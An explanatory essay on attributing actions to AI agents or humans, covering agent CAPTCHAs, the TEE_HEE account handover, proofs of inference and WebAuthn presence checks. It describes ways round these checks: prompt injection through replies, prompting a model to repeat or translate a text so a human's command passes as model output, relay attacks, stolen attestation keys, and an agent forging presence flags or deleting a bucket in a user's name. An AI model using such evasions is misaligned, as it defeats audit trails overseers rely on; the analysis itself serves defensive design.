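A harder puzzle or a shorter deadline reduces the tasks that both the agent and its owner can complete, so no test of ability can admit the agent and exclude its owner. An ordinary CAPTCHA could tell people from programs as long as programs couldn't read the letters.

BOTCHA's answer also isn't tied to the message. The agent computes it from the challenge alone, so whoever holds the token can attach a text prepared beforehand. A web signature that doesn't cover the content of a request has the same gap. *aCAPTCHA* (2026), a paper on verifying agents, describes a project called MoltCaptcha that ties the answer to the message by requiring a text with a set number of characters whose codes add up to a given sum. A prepared text is then useless as it stands, but the person who wrote it can ask a model to reword it until the sum is right.

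*aCAPTCHA* examines five projects of this kind and finds that a short conventional program could solve their challenges without AI. A script that forwards each challenge to a hosted language model would also pass them all. The paper concludes that passing proves only that the visitor is automated. Even that conclusion is too strong if a person can let a program solve the challenge and then write the message herself.

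Moltbook has used such tests too. A copy of its instructions for agents on skills.cat mentions a maths problem that some agents have to solve before a post becomes visible. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that people can get past Moltbook's CAPTCHA by hand or with a language model, then post through agents' accounts by script. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns that produced about 5,000 posts in one minute at their peak.

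The tests can also reject a genuine agent. Lewis mentions that eudaemon_0, the agent with the sub-second gaps, failed one of Moltbook's checks, and that the site briefly suspended it. Lewis notes that an agent may have trouble with such checks if it reads the site only through a separate helper, as eudaemon_0 recommended for security. The helper passes on summaries, so a challenge hidden in the site's content may never reach the part of the agent that could answer it.

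### An account whose makers locked themselves out

A more direct solution is to take the key away from the owner. In October 2024, members of the AI company Nous Research and the blockchain infrastructure organisation Flashbots did this with TEE_HEE, an agent with its own account on X. They wanted to avoid the doubts that surrounded an earlier AI persona, Truth Terminal. A human pasted Truth Terminal's text into X by hand, and followers could not check whether that person had copied it faithfully.

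A new cryptographic key is easy to hand over, because a program in sealed hardware can generate it and never release it. TEE_HEE obtained the key to its Ethereum wallet this way. An account on X is harder, because its makers open it and therefore know the first password. They could also come back through a password reset or a browser that is still logged in. Nous Research describes how the program closed these routes:

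1. The program starts in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX, a form of sealed hardware. The machine has no administrator login, so the makers can stop it but can't look inside.
2. The program asks the makers for the address and password of an email account. It checks that the account has no recovery options, then replaces the password with one it has generated itself.
3. It logs in to the X account and changes that password too. It links the account to the mailbox from step 2, deletes any phone number, disconnects other apps and ends all open sessions.
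4. It produces an attestation that contains the name of the X account.
5. It obtains an OAuth token for reading and posting, and from then on posts every 30 minutes.
6. Seven days after launch, it prints the passwords in a log that the makers can read.

The makers added the last step so that they could recover the account or pass it on to another agent. They could also switch off the machine at any time. Both precautions are sensible, and switching an agent off doesn't affect attribution, because it doesn't let anyone post in the agent's name. So a company could keep its staff from signing as an agent and still let them stop it.

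### What an outsider can check

The attestation has four main parts:

| Part | What an outsider can compare it with |
|---|---|
| Hash of the virtual machine's image and settings | The hash of an image built from the published source code |
| Data chosen by the program | The name of the X account |
| Hardware configuration | Versions of the firmware that are known to be secure |
| Chain of signatures | Intel's public key |

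If all four match and the hardware is sound, the outsider knows that a machine with this image took over an account with this name. To know that the program also locked everybody out, she has to read the code and check that it reaches step 4 only after changing the passwords and closing the other routes. Few followers of an account on X will do that, but one competent reader is enough to find a back door and publish it.

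The program can't block every route into the account. X runs the service and could presumably restore the account to its former owners or publish a post itself. The email provider's administrators could presumably read a message with a reset link. The proof therefore excludes the makers only as long as neither company helps them. Nous Research suggests that platforms could run part of their login systems in sealed hardware as well, which would make it much easier to hand an account over to a program.

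The attestation can also mislead an auditor after the seventh day, when the program prints the passwords. It describes the moment of the handover, but its signature still verifies afterward. A careless auditor could therefore attribute a post from the eighth day to the agent, although the makers could have written it. To avoid this mistake, she would need to check the date of each post, and she would have to trust X for those dates.

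Nous Research mentions an alternative that avoids much of this dependence. The agent could sign each message with its private key, and readers would accept only signed messages as the agent's. Posts by X or by the makers would lack that signature. But most people don't check signatures, whereas everyone can see an account's name.

### Hardware in the hands of its owner

The design needs a chip that stays secure even when its owner attacks it. The owner can open the case, attach equipment to the circuit board and try as often as he likes. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated several physical attacks on sealed hardware in current servers. They placed devices between the processor and its memory to observe or manipulate the data passing through. In some cases they recovered keys that the hardware uses for attestation. An individual could afford the equipment, but the attacks required physical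 access to the machine and considerable skill. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against this kind of attack.

A stolen attestation key is worse for an auditor than a stolen password. The thief can sign a statement that the published program is running in sealed hardware, while running a different program on an ordinary computer that posts whatever he types. The hash, the account name and Intel's signature would all match, so an outsider couldn't tell this statement from a genuine one until Intel learned of the theft and withdrew the key.

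The risk depends on where the machine is. If the makers of an agent rent a server in a large data centre, they can't easily attach anything to it, so an outsider has to trust the data centre's operator instead of the makers. However, an ordinary attestation shows what kind of chip signed it but not which building the chip is in. Alice's employer should run her agent on a company server in a locked room, because the key has to be protected from Alice and she could tamper with a chip in her own laptop.

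### Who chooses the words

If the hardware is sound, the code works as described and nobody else can get into the account, the condition of exclusive control holds. Every post then comes from TEE_HEE, but people can still determine what it posts.

The makers wrote the program and the model's instructions. If the instructions included an order to praise a certain product every Monday, the agent would post the praise by itself, with a valid attestation. Publishing the attested image offers some protection, because outsiders can read any instructions it contains. But the image's hash doesn't cover instructions that the program fetches from elsewhere after it starts.

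The model was also outside the sealed hardware. TEE_HEE sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to language models, and its makers say they trusted OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. Anyone able to change the responses in transit could have written the agent's posts. A proof that a stated model produced the text would rule this out, but someone could still have told the model to repeat a text they supplied.

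People can also dictate to an agent through whatever it reads. An agent on X that takes replies into account may come across "Please post the following sentence", and it may comply. The author could be a stranger or one of the makers under another name. To express this in symbols, let p be the makers' instructions, x everything the model has read since, and M the model. The agent posts

y = M(p, x).

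Exclusive control of the key shows that the agent's program published y. It doesn't restrict who wrote p and x, or how closely y follows them, so a person could even choose every character of y without touching the key.

Nous Research claims that an agent without proof of exclusive ownership is "just a sophisticated puppet". If the makers have the password to an agent's account, nobody can rule out that a person is directing its posts. Giving the agent sole control of the account wouldn't rule that out either, because it could still post what people tell it to.

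Alice's employer would face the same limit. If it kept the agent's key in sealed hardware on a company server, Alice could no longer sign a deletion as the agent, but she could still order one through the chat window and later claim that the agent acted on its own.

To contradict her, her employer would need a link from the log entry to her instruction. The program in the sealed hardware could provide one by adding a hash of everything the model has received to each entry before signing it:

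entry = Sign(k, H(p ‖ x) ‖ action),

with lengths or separators to keep the parts distinct. An auditor who has the transcript can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has removed Alice's order from it. But she could instead put the order in an unsigned document that she knows the agent will read. The transcript would then contain the document, and the auditor would have to find out who wrote it.

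## Proving that a model produced an output

TEE_HEE's language model ran outside the sealed hardware, so its makers had to trust OpenRouter to return what the model had written. A proof of inference, which is evidence that a stated model produced a stated output from a stated input, would reduce the need for that trust. In the case of the missing bucket, it could show that a particular model wrote the deletion command.

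The claim to prove is

y = M(x, r),

where M is the model, x is everything it received, r is the randomness that helped to choose its words, and y is its output. Randomness matters because a language model writes one token at a time. (A token here is a word or part of a word, not a login token as in OAuth.) At each position the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. The same prompt can therefore lead to different replies, but for a given r there should be only one.

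In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where W is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and F is the exact rules of calculation. Two companies can run the same weights but round differently and get different text, so a proof has to fix both W and F. The provider fixes W by publishing a commitment, a short value computed from the weights that the provider can't later match to other weights.

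Most of this research is aimed at providers that sell an expensive model and secretly run a cheaper one. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The audit found 17 such services mentioned in 187 research papers, and 45.83% of the endpoints it evaluated failed a test of the model's identity. An auditor of Alice's log is more likely to suspect Alice than the provider, which usually gains nothing by supporting her account. A method that relies on an honest provider may therefore be good enough for an audit trail, even if it wouldn't satisfy a customer who suspects the provider.

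### Receipts signed by the provider

AEX, Guan's proposal, adds a signed receipt to each reply:

1. The agent's software sends a request with a nonce and a field that asks for a receipt.
2. The provider hashes the nonce and the request, or the parts of the request that the agent's software selected.
3. It runs the model and hashes the complete reply. This includes any tool call, a structured instruction such as "delete bucket logs" that the agent's software then carries out.
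4. It signs the two hashes together and attaches the signature to the reply.

The software can leave parts of the request out of the hash, because gateways often add harmless data such as a tracking number. It can also record in the hash that a field is absent, so that a gateway can't add a list of extra tools without detection. A gateway that is supposed to rewrite requests signs its own receipt, which links the hash before the change to the hash after it.

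Long replies arrive in pieces. If hᵢ is the hash of piece number i, the provider computes

c₀ = H(hashes of the request), cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ hᵢ)

and signs the last value. As in a hash-chained log, a missing, altered or swapped piece changes it. All this takes only hashing and a signature, but Guan has tested the prototype only with simulated services.

A valid receipt shows that the provider vouches for this reply to this request, but not which weights the provider used or whether it added hidden instructions. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating one wants to detect. The objection is serious if a provider's own agents are under suspicion, as OpenAI's were after the break-in at Hugging Face, but it matters less in a dispute between Alice and her employer.

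### Inference in attested hardware

A provider can also run the model in sealed hardware. A standard attestation covers the program's code but not the prompt or the output. To cover a reply, the program must also hash the weights, prompt and output and include those hashes in the attestation. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) designed attestations for individual operations and processed them in batches to save time.

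Auditors then have to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. Duddu and He distrust all software outside the sealed part but don't consider side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from measurements such as timing or power consumption. Anyone holding a stolen attestation key could also sign false statements about replies.

The computing overhead is low, and the large cloud companies already rent out suitable machines. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on related tools for protecting model weights and users' data. Song objects that attestation ties a provider to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

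### Web sessions certified by a third party

Alice may want to prove what a chat website told her even though its operator offers neither receipts nor attestations. A recording from her browser isn't enough, because in TLS the server signs only the opening exchange. After that, both sides protect their messages with shared keys, so Alice could encrypt an invented reply that looks genuine.

TLSNotary, an open-source project, uses a third party called a notary. Alice's computer and the notary each hold part of the session keys, which they keep secret from each other. Together they perform the browser's side of the encryption, and to the website Alice looks like an ordinary visitor. Alice can't fake a message from the server because she doesn't have the full keys while the session lasts. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript without being able to read it. Alice can later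 reveal the whole transcript or only selected passages.

An auditor must trust the notary not to conspire with Alice, because together they could forge any session. The joint encryption is also slow and requires the two computers to exchange much more data than the conversation contains. The auditor learns that the server at a certain address sent y after receiving x, but must still trust the website about which model wrote y. If TEE_HEE had used this method with OpenRouter, it would have proved what OpenRouter sent, but not that OpenRouter had passed on the model's reply unchanged.

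### Running the model again

An auditor who has the weights, the prompt and r can run the model again, but the second reply often differs from the first. Computers usually run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every step, so the order of the steps matters. In the standard format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the model processes at once. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

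The TOPLOC method avoids this problem by comparing activations, the intermediate numbers inside the model, instead of words. The provider records the largest activations in the model's last hidden layer and packs them into a short fingerprint. The auditor runs the finished text through the same model and checks that the activations are close enough to the recorded ones. Reading the text this way is faster than writing it because the model can process all the tokens in parallel. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts reading at 3 to 10 times the speed of writing.

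But a model produces activations for any text it processes, including text that Alice typed. A dishonest provider could run her text through the model, record the activations and submit a fingerprint that passes the check. The fingerprint shows that the text is consistent with a run of the model, not that the model generated it. Rinberg and colleagues call such methods "proofs of reconstructability".

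To show that the model generated the text, a check has to cover how each token was chosen. Suppose the model gives the next word the probabilities 0.6 for "delete", 0.3 for "archive" and 0.1 for "keep". One common procedure uses r to compute a number u between 0 and 1, adds up the probabilities in order, and picks the first word at which the sum exceeds u. The sums here are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, so if u is 0.72, the next word must be "archive". A text with "delete" in that position could have a perfect fingerprint but would fail this check.

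Token-DiFR, which Karvonen developed with other colleagues, works this way and allows for small rounding errors. Rinberg and colleagues report that within 300 tokens it detected almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly compressed the weights to 4 bits each. A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares activations and needs as few as 2 tokens to reach the same accuracy.

The check on r is weaker for short outputs. For a random r, the chance that the model writes exactly y is its probability P(y | x). If the model would write "delete bucket logs" once in a thousand runs, someone who can try different values of r will need about a thousand tries to find one that produces it. So r has to come from a party with no stake in the outcome. Solberg derives r from a number that the client sends, which stops the provider from choosing it. But in a dispute about Alice's agent, the client may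 be Alice, who does have a stake in the outcome.

The auditor also needs the model's weights, which only the provider has if the model is closed. An outside auditor would then have to rely on the provider's own check, which requires the same trust as a signed receipt.

### Cryptographic proofs of the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a claim is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Here the secrets are the weights, and neither the provider nor a chip maker has to be honest. The usual procedure has four steps:

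1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It runs the model and commits to the intermediate results, so that it can't change them later.
3. A hash of these commitments determines random test values, which the provider could not have known in advance.
4. The provider computes a short proof from the test values, and anyone can check the proof against the commitments, the prompt and the reply.

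The test values save the checker from repeating the calculation. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the input is the row (2, 3) and the weights form a matrix with the rows (1, 4) and (5, 2). The result is the row (17, 14), because 2·1 + 3·5 = 17 and 2·4 + 3·2 = 14. For a test value z, the checker compares

17 + 14z with 2(1 + 4z) + 3(5 + 2z).

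With z = 10, both sides are 157. If the provider had claimed (17, 15), the left side would be 167, and the two sides would agree only at z = 0. With larger matrices, a wrong result can pass at a few more values of z, but these are a negligible share of the enormous range of possible values.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses an identity of this kind. The number of conditions needed to prove the product of an *a* × *n* matrix and an *n* × *b* matrix grows with *an* + *nb* instead of *anb*. For two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, that is about two million conditions instead of a billion. Wang applied the method to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. The size of the proof doesn't depend on how many layers the model has.

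Even so, such proofs were too slow to use for a long time. In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues put the proving time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of LLaMA-2. This was partly because older systems proved one pass through the model at a time, so for a whole reply they had to prove the growing text again for every new token. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), recent systems prove an entire generated sequence at once.

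### The proofs of November 2026

Researchers from Anthropic and several partner institutions published FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect when a model has been secretly replaced or an attacker has altered replies on the server. Solberg's Sable and Song's FlashProve-Next followed that month. Song is an independent researcher, and FlashProve-Next is not an Anthropic project despite its name.

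| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion in use per token | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion weights | Qwen3-0.6B, about 0.6 billion weights |
| Time on one graphics processor | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 450.2 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 18.8 MB | 141 MB | 8.4 MB |
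| What it proves | An integer version of the model; by default, one generated token | An integer version of the model; every generated token, the random choices and the end of the reply | Random samples of the ordinary floating-point run |
| Does it hide the weights? | Yes | No | By design, but the formal argument for this version is incomplete |

FlashProve's speed is about 110 tokens per second, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. Generating one takes about 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as running the model with standard software. FlashProve is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema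 que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

The figure of 110 tokens per second includes the text that the model reads as well as the text it writes. Solberg points out that FlashProve by default checks only the most probable next token after the window of text. One token isn't enough to certify a whole deletion command. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, and Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that it was no slower. But this setting also accepts tokens other than the most probable one, so it might not detect that somebody had replaced one plausible word with another. FlashProve doesn't check random choices either, and a reply that somebody has cut short passes as a complete, shorter one.

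Sable comes closest to proving y = M(x, r) in full. Solberg puts the chance of a false proof passing at 2⁻¹⁰³, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The main weakness is that the proof isn't zero-knowledge, so it reveals some information about the calculation, and a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Solberg therefore recommends Sable, as it stands, for auditors and for models whose weights are public.

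Both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because a proof needs a function with exactly one correct result. This version's output can differ from the original's. Sable's most probable token differs from that of the original Qwen2.5-32B at 13.7% of positions in a standard text. In FlashProve, 6.8% or 9.4% of positions differ, depending on the text. If positions were independent, a 200-token reply would match at every position less than once in a million times, even at the 6.8% rate. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point runs matched FlashProve's integer model at every position.

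Despite these differences, Sable's versions of two of the newer Qwen3 models score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But the differences mean that a provider can't run its ordinary model for a year and prove a reply only when somebody disputes it. It would have to serve the integer version from the start.

Song tries to avoid this by checking the ordinary floating-point run within a tolerance for rounding. The provider records intermediate values as it works and later proves that a random sample of steps was correct. If at least half of the steps are wrong, each sampled step has at most a 1 in 2 chance of missing the fraud, so the chance that all 105 samples miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that retried 2⁶⁴ times would have about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success.

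This is a strong guarantee against a provider that runs a cheaper model throughout, but not for an audit trail. Song acknowledges that, at the default settings, a provider can replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. A deletion command may take up only ten tokens in a reply of 500, or 2%. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% would take 6.6 times as much work, and a 2% change would still fall within it.

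### Are such proofs ready?

In September 2026, two months before these results, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways to govern AI models in use and rated zero-knowledge proofs of inference "Requires R&D". On Ansari's four-point scale, this means that the basic research exists but important components are missing and may take roughly 5 to 10 years. Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Participants in a workshop run by the research organisation FAR.AI were more optimistic. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that proving which version of a model is running seems feasible with current methods.

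The November results make 5 to 10 years seem like an overestimate for a provider willing to serve an integer model. Alice's employer doesn't need a proof for every routine action, and at Solberg's price, proofs for fifty disputed deletions a year would cost about three dollars. For closed frontier models, Ansari's rating still seems reasonable. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, but an agent may read many thousands before it acts. Sable handles 16,384 but doesn't hide the weights. Anthropic calls FlashProve a research prototype and has not announced plans to use it in its commercial services.

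### From an output to an action

A proof about a reply says nothing about a bucket until something connects the two. The storage service, or a gateway in front of it, can make this connection by signing a log entry that binds the prompt x, the reply y, the request a that the service received, and the model's commitment C:

entry = Sign(k, H(x) ‖ H(y) ‖ H(a) ‖ C ‖ time ‖ nonce).

To investigate the deletion, an auditor would then:

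1. Hash the stored prompt and reply and compare the results with the entry.
2. Check the receipt, attestation or proof that model C produced y from x.
3. Extract the tool call from y with the agent's published software and confirm that it gives exactly the request a.
4. Confirm that the service carried out a and nothing else.

Without the third step, Alice could delete the bucket by hand and attach a valid proof for a poem her agent wrote a minute earlier. The nonce stops her from reusing an old command and its proof.

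The order of events matters too. Song notes that a proof shows that someone has a valid computation, not which machine carried it out. Alice could delete the bucket in the morning, find a prompt in the afternoon that makes the model write the same command, and obtain a proof for it. Song considers later computation harmless because it saves a provider no money, but Alice isn't trying to save money. The service should therefore record H(x) and H(y) before it carries out the request.

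A complete entry of this kind shows who composed the command, which is only one of the questions in the table of six deletions. The entry is the same whether the agent acted unasked, Alice clicked "approve", or she had the model write fifty commands and submitted the one she liked.

### A model that repeats a given text

Even the word "composed" claims too much. Let t be a text that Alice has written herself, such as a command to delete the bucket. She sends the model

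x = "Repeat the following text exactly: " ‖ t,

and the model replies with y = t. The claim y = M(x, r) is now true, and every method in this section will correctly confirm it. The provider signs the receipt, the chip attests to the right program, the notary certifies the session, the fingerprint matches, and the zero-knowledge proof is valid. Nobody has broken anything, but Alice has a certificate that her own words are a model's output.

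This works for almost any short text. Models sometimes refuse a request or make mistakes when they copy long passages, but a deletion command is short and ordinary. A certificate of model output is therefore weak evidence of who thought of the words. For Alice's employer, this is the second of the two log errors, a human action recorded as AI.

The auditor can detect this by reading the prompt x, where an instruction to repeat t would be obvious. Alice might disguise the instruction by writing the command in French and asking for a translation, or by replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet and asking the model to reverse this. Searching the prompt for the output would then find nothing, but a person who read the prompt would probably understand. The auditor also can't treat every repetition as suspicious, because an agent that deletes the bucket "logs" must have read that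 name somewhere.

Checking whether a model was told to repeat a text requires the whole prompt. Song's system hides system prompts by design, since providers regard them as trade secrets, and an AEX receipt doesn't rule out hidden instructions. In either case, the text could be in a part of the prompt that only the provider sees.

Revealing x can expose private information, because an agent's prompt can contain Alice's earlier conversation, her colleagues' emails and the contents of any file it has opened. Her employer could limit the damage by showing the prompt to one auditor who is bound to secrecy. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could show that y doesn't appear word for word in x, without revealing x. But it would miss the French version, and catching every disguise would require a precise definition of what counts as the model's own contribution, which nobody has.

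### Why no proof can show that a text came from no model

Bob might want the opposite certificate, that no model wrote a certain text t. As a statement about calculations, it would say that

M(x, r) ≠ t for every model M, every input x and all randomness r.

For nearly any short text this is false, because some model will write t if told to. Bob wants to know whether it's true that nobody used a model to write t, which is a fact about the past. A proof of inference establishes only that a particular calculation has a certain result, so it can't rule out that someone ran a different calculation on another computer.

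A provider that kept a complete record of its outputs could state that t isn't among them, but Bob would have to trust that the record was complete and get the same statement from every other provider. Even then, Alice could have run a model with public weights on her laptop, or changed a few words of a reply so that no search would find it. Watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a provider hides in a model's word choices, can't rule out a model either, because a model without a watermark leaves no pattern to find.

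## Proving that a human was present

Bob can't prove that no model helped write his text, but he can try to prove that a person took part. A presence check, such as a touch or a fingerprint, tests whether a live person was at the device when a key signed. If Alice's employer required one for every deletion, her agent couldn't delete a bucket in her name just by getting access to her key, because the key wouldn't sign until somebody touched the device. The check helps prevent the log from recording an AI's action as a human's, but not the reverse, because Alice could still use her agent's key.

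### What a security key signs

Browsers and phones already include a presence check as part of WebAuthn, a standard for logging in with a signing key instead of a password. Most users know these keys as passkeys. The authenticator is the device or program that holds the key, such as a USB security key, a phone or a chip inside a laptop. W3C, the consortium that sets technical standards for the web, published the current version as *Web Authentication* (2026).

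Suppose Alice has registered a USB security key with the storage service, which has stored the public key. When she asks to delete a bucket, the service can demand a fresh signature:

1. The service sends a nonce, here called the challenge.
2. Alice's browser writes a short text, the client data, which contains the challenge, the web address that asked for the signature and the type of operation.
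3. The browser passes a hash of this text to the security key, along with the service's name.
4. The security key waits until somebody touches it.
5. It then assembles the authenticator data, which include a hash of the service's name, a set of flags and a counter, and signs them together with the hash from step 3.
6. The service checks the signature and compares the challenge, the address and the flags with what it expects.

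The signature is

σ = Sign(sk, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data)),

and the signed information looks roughly like this:

```
client data:         type       "webauthn.get"
                     challenge  "q83vEjRWeJA..."
                     origin     "https://storage.example"
authenticator data:  service    hash of "storage.example"
                     flags      user present = 1, user verified = 0
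                     counter    212
```

The "type" field works like a signature prefix. It has one value when a user registers a new key and another when they use an existing one, so an attacker can't pass off one kind of response as the other. The challenge prevents replay. The signature covers the flags, so an agent that intercepts the response can't change a flag from 0 to 1 without invalidating the signature.

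### "User present" and "user verified"

The "user present" flag means that someone completed a simple interaction with the authenticator, usually a touch. By W3C's definition, this test doesn't check a fingerprint or PIN, so anyone who touches the authenticator can set the flag.

The "user verified" flag means that the authenticator also checked something like a PIN, a fingerprint or a face. This check is meant to distinguish one user from another, but it doesn't tell the service who the user is. If Alice and Bob know the same PIN, or have both registered a fingerprint on the device, the authenticator treats them as one user. By default, services request verification but accept responses without it, so an employer who wants to rely on the flag has to require verification and keep the signed response in the log.

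The authenticator sets both flags itself, so a service that reads "user present = 1" is relying on the authenticator's report that somebody touched it. When a key reports verification for the first time, the service has no reason yet to trust the authenticator's check. W3C therefore requires the service to confirm the user in some other way before counting the verification flag as a login factor.

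Attestation can give the service a reason to believe that someone touched the key. When Alice registers her security key, the device can sign the new public key with a second key certified by the manufacturer. Her employer can then look up whether that model requires a touch.

This reason no longer holds if the authenticator is ordinary software, which W3C allows. The standard requires such a program to test for presence too, but the program could set the flag to 1 without testing, and the response would look the same.

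| Alice's authenticator | What supports the "user present" flag |
|---|---|
| Security key with the manufacturer's attestation | The manufacturer's certificate and the design of the hardware |
| Security key without attestation | Nothing that the service can check |
| Passkey that syncs between devices | At most an attestation for the device that created the key, which may not be the one that signed |
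| Program on Alice's laptop | The program, and every other program that can control it |

An agent that can operate Alice's password manager might therefore be able to produce a response with both flags set. Her employer can avoid this by accepting only passkeys that cannot leave the device, since another flag shows whether an authenticator may back up a passkey. One W3C example is an employer that mails its staff a security key with such a passkey already on it.

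Even then, the employer has to require a touch for every deletion, because after a single touch at login, Alice's agent could delete things in the same session.

### Cloudflare and the drinking bird

Cloudflare tried to use this touch as general proof of being human. Meunier announced the experiment, called Cryptographic Attestation of Personhood, in *Humanity wastes about 500 years per day on CAPTCHAs* (2021). The figure in the title is a rough estimate that assumes 4.6 billion internet users each spend 32 seconds on a CAPTCHA every ten days.

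In Cloudflare's experiment, a visitor clicked "I am human", plugged in a security key and touched it, which took about five seconds. Her browser ran a WebAuthn registration with the same user name for everyone. Cloudflare ignored the new key and checked only whether the attestation came from a manufacturer it trusted. Security keys from one batch, normally at least 100,000, share an attestation certificate, so Cloudflare couldn't tell from the certificate which key a visitor had used.

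Meunier conceded that a machine could press the button. A drinking bird, a toy that tips forward and swings back by itself, would pass if it could trigger the touch sensor. But he argued that the bird could work only as fast as the hardware produced attestations, which was slower than professional CAPTCHA-solving services, and that Cloudflare would keep its other defences against bots.

This is a good answer for a website that wants less spam. At one attestation every five seconds, a bird would pass 17,280 checks a day. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports that human labour for CAPTCHAs sold for as little as one dollar per thousand in 2010, so solving that many would have cost about $17. The bird therefore gives an attacker little that he couldn't already buy. But Alice's auditor cares about one particular deletion, and a single press of the sensor is enough to falsify the record of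 it.

Later in 2021, Evans and Whalen extended the experiment to many more security keys and to the fingerprint and face readers of phones and laptops (*More devices, fewer CAPTCHAs, happier users*). They summed up the resulting message as "someone correctly entered a fingerprint on this trustworthy device".

The approach that spread afterwards didn't require a touch. From 2022, Apple devices could give websites an anonymous token based on an attestation of the hardware, and Cloudflare notes that users don't have to do anything. According to Cloudflare's *Private Access Tokens*, the tokens assure developers that a visitor comes from "an authentic device and signed application". iTnews' *Challenged by CAPTCHAs?* reported that Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for CAPTCHAs, combined these tokens with limited browser fingerprinting, which recognises a browser by its technical characteristics.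 The tokens save people time, but they are weaker evidence of presence than a touch, because a genuine phone with a genuine browser can run while nobody is holding it.

### A-Tag and the trembling hand

In *A-Tag* (November 2026), Gharib, Burns and Zizi propose making a signature on a file depend on small movements of a person's hand. Nerves and muscles cause these movements even when she tries to hold her hand still, and an ordinary phone's motion sensors can detect them. A mechanical toy such as a drinking bird should fail this check.

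Before first use, the phone's secure chip generates a key pair. The app sends the public key to A-Tag's server with an attestation that the key is in hardware, and the server checks that the app is genuine. It then enters the key in a log that only allows additions, and regularly publishes a commitment to the log on a public ledger. To tag a file f, such as a written approval for deleting a bucket:

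1. The app computes the file's hash, H(f).
2. A part of the app called the authenticator checks that the phone hasn't received more than ten requests in the last minute.
3. The phone records its own motion for one second, and a classifier decides whether a live person is holding it.
4. If so, the authenticator asks the chip to sign H(f) together with an identifier for the key, a presence flag and a counter.
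5. The signature and the signed data form the tag, which anyone can pass on with the file.
6. A verifier hashes the file again, obtains the public key from the server, confirms that nobody has revoked it and checks the signature.

Tagging took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on the two phones tested, mostly because of the one-second recording. The tag contains no motion data, so a verifier can't repeat the liveness test and has to accept its result.

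The test's error rate therefore matters. Gharib and colleagues report a false acceptance rate of 0.00015 on Android, or about nine in 61,000 attempts, and no false acceptances in 40,000 attempts on iPhones. At the Android rate, a phone limited to ten attempts per minute would get its first false tag after about 11 hours on average, and about 150 false tags in the 69 days it would need to make a million attempts. The iPhone result doesn't rule out a small error rate. If the true rate were 75 in a million, 40,000 attempts would still produce no false acceptances about 5% of the time.

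These figures come from an anonymous preprint that was still under review, and Gharib and colleagues don't explain what the attempts consisted of. A low error rate for phones lying on a table would be weak evidence that the system could reject a motor built to imitate a hand. An attacker who found one movement that worked could repeat it, and would then succeed far more often than the average. All three authors work for Aerendir Mobile, the company behind the system, and nobody outside the company has published a test of it.

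A-Tag also depends on the phone's software. The chip protects the key, but the authenticator, which is part of the app, controls requests for signatures. Gharib and colleagues state this in their assumptions, although one of their proofs attributes the enforcement to the chip. An attacker who takes control of the app can have the chip sign without any liveness test, and the tag will look the same as any other. They assume that no attacker can do this or feed the app invented sensor readings.

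In a relay attack, the attacker forwards his requests to a phone in a real person's hand, so he needs no such break-in. A worker could hold the phone all day while a bot sends it files, and at ten tags a minute would certify 600 files an hour. Gharib and colleagues include relay attacks in their threat model but don't analyse them separately, and their definition of security doesn't rule them out. Under this definition, as in the unforgeability game, the attacker may request signatures on files of his choice, and a tag he obtains this way doesn't count as a forgery if the liveness test succeeds.

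The same gap exists on Alice's own phone. In the published protocol, the phone never shows her the file or prompts her to confirm anything. If a program on the phone requests a tag while she is reading the news, her hand will pass the test. In this respect the tag is weaker evidence than a touch, which requires her to do something.

Gharib and colleagues state that a tag is not meant to show who the person was, whether she reviewed the file, whether a human created it, or when she tagged it. Because the tag doesn't show the time, Alice could tag her approval after the bucket was deleted, so the storage service would have to record the tag before the deletion, as with a proof of inference.

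### Personhood credentials

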